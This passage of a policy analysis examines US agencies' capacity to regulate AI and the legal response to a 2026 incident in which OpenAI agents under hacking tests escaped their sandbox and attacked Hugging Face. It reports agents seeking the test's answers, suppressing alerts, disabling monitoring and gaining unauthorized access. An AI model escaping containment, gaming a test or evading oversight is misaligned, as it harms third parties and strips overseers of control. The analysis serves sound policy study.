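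The bureau's staff union sued over the layoffs and won an injunction that has kept the remaining staff in place. In July both sides agreed to pause the case until the Senate votes on a new director (National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026)). But employees who keep their jobs may still be unable to work. The bureau's inspector general found that stop-work orders had temporarily kept staff from doing enforcement, supervision and other work (Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026)).

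Staff losses have also weakened the bureau's own computer security. Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures* reports that auditors found serious weaknesses the bureau had not fixed promptly. Such weaknesses would matter a great deal at a frontier AI regulator, because an office holding unpublished test results or details of how a model's safeguards fail would attract the kind of attacker it was set up to stop.

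The Justice Department's civil rights division could recover its headcount without recovering the expertise it lost. It has lost about 75 percent of its career attorneys since January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Civil Rights Group Probes Depleted DOJ Oversight of Local Police* (2026). In July 2026 the division's head announced that she had sworn in more than 100 new attorneys and staff. *Civil Wrongs* (Everson, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes them as replacements rather than additions, and as opponents of the division's traditional mission.

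The administration has asked for 639 posts in the division in 2027, not far below the 2024 level. The Justice Department's *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance* assigns 12 of the new posts to gun rights and 11 to ending illegal diversity programs. Fair lending and fair housing are still on the division's list of priorities, but they come last.

### How many could work on AI

Most employees of these agencies are lawyers, investigators and support staff, so total headcount is a poor measure of AI expertise. In 2024, the Justice Department's civil rights division had 466 attorneys and three people in mathematics or statistics jobs, according to the department's *Summary of Requirements*. Some of its 17 social scientists may also have had statistical training. The division also buys expertise, but it planned to spend $7.7 million on outside advisory services in 2026, down from $20 million in 2024.

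The FTC opened an Office of Technology in 2023. Its first head expected to hire about 12 people, roughly doubling the agency's technologists, according to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. That suggests a total of about 24. In 2019 the FTC told Congress that about 40 of its staff worked on privacy and data security. If both groups were still that size, about 64 people, or 5 percent of the 2024 staff, had directly relevant experience. Only the technologists, about 2 percent of staff, could be expected to judge whether a model evaluation was sound, and not all of them would know machine learning.

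In February 2025 Jake Denton, a former technology policy researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replaced the head of that office (Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025)). An acting chief now runs it, according to the FTC's *Bureau Directors*. Chairman Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency needs its 2027 budget increase for expensive lawsuits and to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. He did not mention engineers. The EEOC, by contrast, is asking for 15.6 percent more for technology and plans cases that need economists and statisticians, according to an employers' association in CWC's *EEOC Budget Request Points To Bigger, Data-Driven Enforcement* (2026).

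Many more people could work on the simpler cases. The FTC used alert logs and contracts to support its claims about Rite Aid's cameras, and an ordinary investigator could use similar records to show that a developer ignored its own warnings. The staff shortage becomes serious when a case depends on whether a test was good enough.

The frontier offices are small too, but technical staff make up much more of them:

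| Office | Staff | Money | Pay | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center in the Commerce Department | Dozens | Up to $10 million set aside by Congress for 2026 | Federal scale, with a ceiling just under $200,000 | Computer scientists and measurement specialists |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | £66 million a year | £65,000 to £145,000 for technical posts | Researchers and engineers, some from AI companies |
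| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 | Part of the European Commission's budget | Contract posts from roughly €4,000 a month | Technology specialists, lawyers, economists and policy staff |

By these figures the British institute has at least four times as many technical staff as the FTC had technologists. It adds a technical allowance to their normal civil service salary, and at the top grade the allowance has been larger than the salary. Even so, AI companies were advertising research jobs in 2025 that paid more than $300,000 before stock.

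Agencies have long faced a similar pay gap when hiring lawyers, since large US firms pay new graduates $225,000. Lawyers accept the lower salary partly because they get to run big cases early in their careers. The nearest equivalent for a researcher is the chance to test unreleased models, which the British institute can offer but the FTC cannot.

### The retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law to the extent that it imposes disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind most algorithmic discrimination cases. The order told several agencies, including the FTC, to review pending cases that relied on the theory. It also asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its practical effect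 depended on the agency and the law.

In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact by the end of the month. The people who had filed them could still sue, generally within 90 days of receiving a notice from the agency, but without a government investigation to support their case. The law has not changed. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday relies on disparate impact.

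The Justice Department went further in December 2025, when it repealed the parts of its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act that barred organizations receiving its grants, such as police departments, from practices with a racially disparate impact. Private plaintiffs could not take over enforcement, because the Supreme Court had held in 2001 that individuals cannot sue under such rules and had read Title VI itself as covering only intentional discrimination. A police force that uses a grant to buy biased prediction software may still violate other laws, but the department can no longer enforce the repealed rules against it.

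The CFPB proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and has since done so. Black and colleagues point out that this does not settle whether the act itself prohibits disparate impact, as courts have consistently found. Borrowers can still sue, and courts no longer have to defer to the bureau's reading of the act. But the act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, so a lender that stops testing its models has a new but untested defense.

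Housing law is the most secure. In January 2026 the housing department proposed dropping its own disparate-impact rule, but the Supreme Court had held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. A tenant like Mary Louis could therefore still bring the same case against a scoring company.

A later administration could reverse each of these changes, though new rules take time and would probably face lawsuits. Rebuilding the staff would take longer. Lenders in the fair lending interviews attributed much of their testing to examiners. Examiners who leave take with them years of knowledge about which explanations to believe.

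Some states have moved the other way. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that expressly cover automated tools, and New York added disparate-impact liability to its human rights law the same month. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. California has shown similar intentions in its employment regulations, as has Massachusetts in its settlement with Earnest.

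These states have limited money and staff. Maryland's civil rights commission has a budget of $7.4 million and 49 regular posts. Part of its money comes from the EEOC and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), for investigating complaints (Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Commission on Civil Rights* (2026)). Nationally, the EEOC set aside $30 million for state, local and tribal agencies in 2026, and HUD has requested $26 million for their fair housing work in 2027. Twelve states have no agency that receives the housing grants, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance, a campaign group. Attorneys general have larger offices and their own budgets, and could keep working if federal grants stopped.

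None of this directly affects the FTC's power over frontier AI, because a missing safeguard or a badly isolated test can be unfair without any comparison between groups. It does harm frontier work indirectly. The agencies are losing practice at asking a company which alternatives it tried and why it rejected them, which a safety regulator would need to do constantly.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

By law, no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners can belong to one party. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, writing that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities" (NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*). The FTC Act let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's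 Executor*, which also concerned the FTC.

On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who use it. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases and sues in federal court, and the majority counted all of these as executive power. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the early history was far less clear than the majority claimed.

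The decision formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The EEOC is very likely one of them. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Roberts named the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices without ordinary executive power, but did not name agencies such as the EEOC.

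The majority's reasoning would also cover a new frontier AI commission. The majority wrote that an agency uses executive power whenever it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Licensing models, fining developers and ordering a company to withdraw a model all fit that description. In a separate ruling the same day, the Federal Reserve kept its protection because of its "distinct historical tradition", which an agency founded in 2027 would not have.

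Before 2025, the president could choose the FTC's chair but had to wait for the other commissioners' terms to end. Now, if the commissioners vote to ask a judge to block a model that the White House considers important to competition with China, the president can dismiss the majority before the agency's lawyers file. A developer that knows this will take its objections to the White House, and may not need to win in court. A president alarmed by an AI incident can also replace commissioners who refuse to act.

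The loss of the minority commissioners also makes published dissents less likely. A dissent can matter later, as Ferguson's did in the Rytr case. The FTC's 2027 budget request lists only Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. With no Democrat on the commission, nobody with access to a confidential investigation has a clear reason to object publicly if the agency quietly closes it.

*Slaughter* changes less than it may seem to. Earlier presidents already shaped the FTC through appointments, and the agency's priorities shifted with elections. The case makes little difference to the Commerce Department's testing center, which was never independent. Britain's AI Security Institute is not independent either.

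Congress can still make it harder for a president to control an agency. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a minimum number of members for a vote, or a supermajority that would need a member of the minority party. Both depend on the minority seats being filled, and both slow an agency down. The EEOC needs three members for formal votes, and after Trump dismissed two Democratic members in January 2025, it could not hold a formal vote until October. A frontier AI regulator could not wait that long in an emergency, so a sensible law would let staff issue short-term emergency orders and require members to vote on them afterwards.

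Congress could also create an independent body that only gathers information for Congress. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes a passage in which the Supreme Court majority allows independent agencies that help Congress "with its functions". Such a body could probably test models and publish the results, much as the Government Accountability Office audits federal programs, but it could not fine a developer or order a model off the market.

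Lawmakers also put pressure on the FTC. At a Senate hearing on the agency's independence, Senator Ted Cruz, who once ran its policy planning office, complained of settlements that "read more like legislation than case-specific remedies" (Tech Policy Press' *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*). Yet the court in the LabMD case threw out the FTC's order because it was too vague. The FTC may therefore struggle to write orders specific enough for the courts without drawing objections from the senators who oversee its budget.

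### Too weak, or weakened on purpose

The figures support an argument against giving these agencies responsibility for frontier AI. The EEOC has more charges per employee than it did two years ago, the housing office has lost more than 40 percent of its staff, and the CFPB may lose half of its remaining employees. Few people at these agencies can assess a frontier model. If they were given the job in 2027, they would probably do it badly and do less for people like Louis and Mobley, who have few other places to seek help.

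But the cuts were a choice, and a new agency could be cut too. The CFPB, the youngest of the five, is the best evidence for this. Congress designed it in 2010 to resist political pressure, with money from outside the annual budget and a director whom the president could remove only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down the director's protection in 2020. In 2025, Congress cut the bureau's funding limit, and the bureau's leaders told staff to stop working. A frontier AI agency with the same design would start without protection for its director and could lose its protected funding in one budget bill.

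Money is not the main obstacle to creating a unit of frontier AI specialists at the FTC, which could afford one now but has not asked for it. The agency's 2027 budget request includes $282.2 million in pay and benefits for 1,183 people, or about $239,000 each. At that average, 50 specialists would cost about $12 million a year, roughly 3 percent of the agency's 2026 budget. Without new money, they would have to replace other staff.

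The administration cut the agencies whose missions it disliked, but it kept the Commerce Department's testing center and expanded its agreements to more companies. A defender of new institutions can therefore argue that frontier safety might survive politically where fair lending did not. That is plausible, but the center cannot compel developers to do anything, so its treatment is weak evidence about what would happen to an office that blocked a major release.

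On balance, the weakness of the older agencies is a good reason not to give them frontier work in the next year or two, but it gives little reason to expect a new agency to last. The statute's wording may matter more than which agency gets the job. When the CFPB's deputy director recommended cutting the staff to 556, Gradler (2026) had to argue in *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* that the bureau could still meet its statutory obligations. The FTC Act does not require the FTC to investigate any particular AI developer. A frontier law could require the regulator to inspect each large developer every year and publish the date of each inspection. A president could still appoint an indifferent director, but the public would see a missed inspection, and Congress could let states or injured companies sue over it.

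## Consumer-protection law and the AI incidents of 2026

The older agencies had already lost many of their staff when they faced their first direct test involving frontier AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets. No federal statute on frontier AI applied, so officials relied on general consumer-protection law and, in California, on the centuries-old doctrine of public nuisance.

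### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had turned off the safeguards that normally keep them from attacking anyone. It ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the models off the open internet, but they got out. According to KQED's summary of OpenAI's account, the models targeted Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to the test.

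The attack lasted about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) summarizes the state's allegations that around 1,200 agents took part in a shared message board, about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, and the attack involved roughly 17,600 actions. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on July 16. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

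The known damage was modest. Ian Reynolds, Hugging Face's AI policy manager, said the agents had read no datasets, models or other user records, according to MLex (2026). The company still had to spend time investigating and repairing its systems.

Hacking is a federal crime, but the main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack, but a civil case can succeed against a company that was only careless.

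### From disclosure to lawsuit

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models attacked Hugging Face | 0 |
| August 3 | Iowa announces a letter to OpenAI from 15 states | 13 |
| August 24 | Alabama announces a subpoena | 34 |
| September 30 | California serves a subpoena; an FTC official confirms a separate investigation | 71 |
| October 14 | Eight states sue over chatbot harms, and Iowa adds a claim about testing | 85 |
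| October 15 | News outlets report FTC demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | 86 |
| November 16 | California sues | 118 |

The states began with a letter, a step that required little effort. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced the letter, in which 15 states asked the company to preserve its documents. The signatories, all Republicans, told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Such early notice is valuable in an AI case because much of the evidence is in logs, which companies often delete on a schedule. A company that destroys records after receiving such a letter risks penalties in any later lawsuit.

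Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall then announced a subpoena about OpenAI's oversight and safeguards (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). He did not need to name an injured Alabama resident first. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, told MLex that consumer-protection statutes are most flexible when used by attorneys general, who can pursue a broad violation without tying it to one consumer. Alabama's law also has a catch-all clause against any other "unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive" practice in trade.

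California had a head start because its attorney general, Rob Bonta, was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state consumer-protection, privacy and civil rights law. The same office therefore enforces discrimination law and supervises a frontier developer.

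California took 118 days just to start its case, which is quick for law enforcement. The FTC sued Wyndham more than two years after the last of the hotel group's data breaches. But OpenAI kept developing models throughout those 118 days. It announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1, according to the state. No official ordered the pause or had any say in when it ended.

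### Whether SB 53 covered the event

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The law generally requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the intrusion did none of these.

KQED also reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is arguably narrower than that. It belongs to a category for models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it applies to evaluations designed to bring out that behavior. OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, so a state lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but would still have to prove the deception and the increased risk.

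A broader reporting rule would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI disclosed it within days of learning about it. The rule would have mattered much more for incidents that nobody outside the company noticed. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), the state says the company had disclosed only 28 of them. If so, the public didn't know about at least 52 incidents, and SB 53 probably required OpenAI to report few or none of those.

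SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to do the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework calls for. That seems to violate SB 53, but the complaint's cover page lists only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. Bonta may still use SB 53 indirectly, because a violation of another law also violates the Unfair Competition Law.

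### What California alleges

In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and each is a separate basis for liability. Bonta alleges both carelessness and deception.

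The carelessness claim is that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that in the weeks before it, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings and the alleged earlier escapes could count against OpenAI, as the first two break-ins did against Wyndham.

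The deception claim is simpler because the judge only has to compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, as in the FTC's cases over weapons scanners and face recognition. OpenAI assured users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and Bonta says neither was true.

OpenAI can reply that its promises about its test environment did not matter to consumers, because nobody buys a chatbot subscription on that basis. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology suggested to MLex in August that a state could respond by treating the company's emphasis on safety as part of its brand. Deception law also perversely favors developers that promise nothing about their testing, because they have no promises to break. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

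The state's case depends on the other incidents. Bonta says that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorized access to code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and that a swarm of them obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. If he is right, the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern, and escapes during testing are common enough to be "likely" in the ordinary sense of the word. The earlier difficulty with frontier risks was that a catastrophe has no record of smaller harms behind it, but the state now says that loss of control has such a record.

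The figure of 80 still warrants caution. Nobody has published the full list, and both an attack on a hospital database and an agent opening a web page it was supposed to leave alone could count as a loss of control.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he also said the company had, since July, published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

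Other organizations have had similar failures. LawAI (2026) notes that by August 24, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had each announced a serious one. Anthropic's four known break-ins were fewer than the other company's, but the two companies counted different things, so the comparison is weak.

This defense has limited legal force. Following common practice can be evidence of reasonable care, but it does not prove it. In a 1932 case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, although most of the industry also went without them. The complaint about selective enforcement is fairer as a criticism of policy. If only the developer with the most visible accident faces a lawsuit, the others learn mainly to hide theirs.

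### Why the state added public nuisance

California defines a nuisance broadly, as something that harms health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The classic example is factory smoke that drifts over a town. A public official can ask a judge to order the factory to remove the cause, a remedy called abatement.

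Nuisance law avoids the weakest point in the consumer-protection claim because it requires no sale or customer. Alan Raul, president of the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that it was a "stretch" to apply consumer law to an internal, noncommercial test that did not affect consumers directly. Nuisance law also suits a continuing danger, because the state can ask for the cause to be removed before another intrusion occurs. Bonta argues that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

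The state still has to show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, which involves weighing the seriousness of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. Testing models for hacking skill is plainly useful, so, as with the FTC's unfairness test, Bonta will have a stronger case if he challenges the missing precautions rather than the testing. Raul also doubted that the Hugging Face attack would be a good test of nuisance law, because there was no "obviously significant" damage beyond the company's cleanup. He said this at the end of August, before Bonta had described the other incidents. Those incidents may help Bonta show that a considerable number of people are affected, though he will have to prove what harm each incident caused.

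Earlier nuisance cases have had different results. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not extend to making and selling a lawful product. California's courts have been more receptive to nuisance claims, and in 2017 a state appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous.

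OpenAI's agents resemble the factory's smoke more than opioids or paint. No customer bought or used them. They left the company's premises and interfered with other people's property, which is the kind of harm nuisance law began with. The claim is therefore more plausible than it first appears. But the lead-paint case took 19 years, from 2000 to a settlement in 2019, which is a very long time in AI development.

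### What a court could order

Bonta wants an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, surrender of profits, and penalties of up to $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The size of the penalties depends almost entirely on how the judge counts. With both defendants liable at the maximum rate, the possibilities include these:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
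| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each Californian misled about safety (hypothetical) | 1 million | $5 billion |

California courts have no single method for counting violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, based on the number of misleading marketing communications. The deception claim could therefore be worth far more than the claim about the attack, even though the attack is what frightened people. If the judge counted by incident, two defendants would pay at most $5,000 for each one, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

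Bonta is asking for profits, a remedy the FTC has mostly lacked since the *AMG* decision. The amount will be hard to calculate because the models in the July test included one that OpenAI had not released, and an experiment earns nothing by itself. The state would have to show that careless testing saved the company money or brought later products to market sooner.

The injunction matters most for safety and is the hardest part to write. A judge could require staff to watch hacking tests live, set a time limit for detecting and stopping an escape, and require an outside expert to try to break out of the sandbox before each series of tests. A court could check compliance with each requirement, which would avoid the vagueness that made the FTC's order against LabMD unenforceable. An order only to keep such tests off the internet would not be enough, because OpenAI had already tried to isolate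 the test in this incident.

An order with such terms could be obsolete before the first appeal if it relied on 2026 monitoring software. Boone notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

### Chatbot cases are easier

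Other states have sued OpenAI over more familiar harms. Florida sued in June, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about a product that encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and collected children's data.

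These cases fit consumer-protection law well because they involve a product on sale, promises to parents, and users who were hurt. They resemble the cases state attorneys general have brought against social media companies. Even if OpenAI lost all of them, that would do little to show whether a state can regulate an experiment no customer sees.

All eight states mention rogue agents, but only Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Iowa filed that count a month before California sued, so an Iowa court might rule on the question first.

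Spreading the issue across state courts has drawbacks. Bernard and Hendrix expect nine courts to consider many of the same chatbot claims in parallel. A company that tests its models in a single research environment cannot follow different testing rules for each state. If several of these courts also ordered changes to testing, OpenAI could face conflicting requirements, or could meet the strictest one everywhere.

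### How much officials could find out

General law let the states investigate quickly. Alabama could issue a subpoena in August without waiting for a new statute, and Bonta's investigation produced at least one important fact, the admission of more than 80 incidents, a number that had not been disclosed under any frontier AI law.

The access was poor in other ways. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents only in general terms. He alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. His account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement about constructive engagement, and a judge may have to decide which is accurate. A state generally needs a court's help to enforce a subpoena if the recipient resists. By suing, Bonta gained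 the right to demand evidence under a judge's supervision, though that process can be slow, as the *Mobley* case shows.

Officials also depended heavily on what others chose to reveal. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it. If its security staff had missed it, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice, and the states would have had nothing to investigate. A small business or a school district would be less likely to catch a skilled intruder and less able to trace the intrusion to its source.

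Much of the later evidence came from OpenAI itself. Bonta cites its reports on suppressed alerts and on the difficulty of supervising better models. These reports help other developers avoid the same failures, but they are now part of the case against OpenAI. Unless the law requires every developer to report, a company that discloses its failures faces more legal risk than one that stays silent. This is the strongest form of OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. Requiring every developer to report all serious escapes would address it better than dropping the lawsuit would.

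Wilf-Townsend told MLex that regulators should ideally know what is happening inside these companies before a serious incident. He supported the states' use of flexible laws but thought it would be a mistake to conclude that more specific AI laws were unnecessary. Bank-style examiners could have asked about OpenAI's monitoring in June, but Bonta's lawyers did not demand records until after the attack.

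### The FTC's investigation

The federal response is less visible. On September 30, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The agency deserves some credit for foresight, unless the investigation began with a different subject and later widened.

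In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each and sought testimony from Anthropic executives. Its 2023 demand to OpenAI was 20 pages long. Curi (2026) first reported the new demands for Axios in *Scoop*, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* linked them to growing public concern about frontier models.

The FTC says it is investigating potential harm to consumers. That purpose falls within its statute but fits the incidents awkwardly, because the direct victims were organizations. The FTC would probably rely on harm to those organizations' customers, or argue that the developers misled their own customers about safety. It has not announced charges and may end the investigation without any, as it apparently did with its 2023 inquiry.

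Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a federal body for the most advanced AI, which the administration calls super intelligence. His dual role could ease the agency's shortage of technical staff. If the force lets FTC lawyers borrow evaluators from the Commerce Department's testing center, the lawyers could write much better questions for the investigation than they could alone. The FTC could also share what it learns from its demands with other officials, within the limits of confidentiality.

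The arrangement also weakens the FTC's claim to independence. Its chairman helps run a body that serves the administration's AI policy while his agency decides whether to charge the companies that policy depends on. The investigation became public one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). A company could read that timing as a warning to keep its promises, or as a sign that good relations with the White House were its best defense.

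### Why METR's inclusion matters

METR could be included as a source of evidence rather than as a suspect. Its staff have reviewed Anthropic's models and risk reports and have seen material that the company withheld from the public, so they could tell investigators where to look. The FTC can demand information from anyone who has relevant evidence, not only from companies it suspects. Charging METR would be much harder because it is a nonprofit.

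Even a demand for evidence could get the government one useful set of files but leave the next evaluator with fewer. Developers give METR access voluntarily because it promises to protect confidential information, and a developer that expects METR's notes to reach the FTC may show it less.

In 2025 the FTC also sent such a demand to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group that had reported on advertising beside extremist posts on Elon Musk's social network X. That August a federal judge blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the reporting. No public evidence shows a similar motive in METR's case, but METR publishes assessments that embarrass AI companies, and the president can now dismiss any commissioner who resists him.

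Meta had also disclosed a serious containment failure by August, yet reports of the October demands name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies' incidents were the best known, and the FTC may be investigating others privately, so the omission is weak evidence of political selection. Still, outsiders cannot rule it out, because FTC investigations are confidential and no Democrat remains on the commission to object.

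State enforcement is political too, since voters elect the attorneys general of California, Alabama and Iowa. Bonta also has a personal stake in showing that the safety commitments he accepted in 2025 meant something. But fifteen Republican attorneys general and a Democrat in California pursued the same company over the same attack, which makes it hard to dismiss the effort as partisan. Bonta must also defend his allegations in open court, where OpenAI can answer them and the public can read both sides. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

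## Whether one mission helps or displaces the other

The FTC and the state attorneys general are investigating AI developers with lawyers who would otherwise work on fraud, privacy or discrimination. The frontier work could make the older work easier (complementarity) or draw staff away from it (crowding-out). Economic theory gives some reason to expect either effect, and a few governments have already tried giving both missions to one institution.

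### Effort drifts to what supervisors can count

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard analysis of this problem in 1991. They considered a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Paying for measured results draws effort away from the other tasks. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on anything the test doesn't cover. So the employer may do better to pay a flat salary.

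How much the other task suffers depends on how the two interact. In a simple version of the model, a worker puts effort t₁ and t₂ into two tasks, earns r₁ and r₂ per unit of effort, and bears a cost of ½t₁² + ½t₂² + kt₁t₂. The worker's best choice for the second task is

t₂ = (r₂ − kr₁) / (1 − k²)

Here k lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if work on one task makes the other harder and negative if it makes the other easier. If k is 0.5 and both rewards are 1, the worker puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. Raising the first reward to 1.5 doubles effort on the first task and halves effort on the second, to 0.33. If k is −0.5, the same raise increases effort on the second task from 2 to 2.33. In this model, frontier work crowds out discrimination work if k is positive and complements it if k is negative. Nobody has measured the sign of k for these two missions.

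Agencies rarely pay staff by results, but Congress judges their leaders by the results they can report. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the law professor Eric Biber argued that government agencies with conflicting goals tend to neglect the goals that are hard to measure. The US Forest Service is a familiar example, since it could count the timber it sold much more easily than the wildlife it protected.

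Work against discrimination is easier to measure than work on frontier AI risks. The EEOC can report how many charges it resolved and how much money it won for workers. An office that prevented an epidemic would have nothing to count, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether its staff worked hard or did nothing. The theory therefore predicts that an older agency would favor discrimination cases over frontier work. The agency could also favor individual complaints over investigations of biased algorithms, since staff can close many complaints in the time it takes to investigate one hiring model.

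The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, fits the theory closely. It collected billions of dollars a year from oil and gas leases and inspected offshore rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, a presidential commission found that revenue had taken priority over safety. The department split the agency into three.

But a disaster can reverse an agency's priorities. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI moved hundreds of agents from drug, fraud and other criminal cases to counterterrorism. An agency with both AI missions might similarly neglect frontier risks until the first deadly incident, then neglect discrimination.

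Banking shows that neglecting one mission can damage the other. Before 2010, the Federal Reserve had to both keep banks sound and protect their customers. Congress gave it power over abusive mortgages in 1994, but it did not adopt broad rules against them until July 2008, after the mortgage market had collapsed. Congress then moved most of the consumer work to the CFPB. Stricter protection for borrowers might have prevented some of the bad loans that later threatened the banks. An AI regulator could likewise learn from ordinary users' complaints that a developer monitors its models badly, although a biased tenant score would reveal little about the risk of a cyberattack.

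### A forty-person agency

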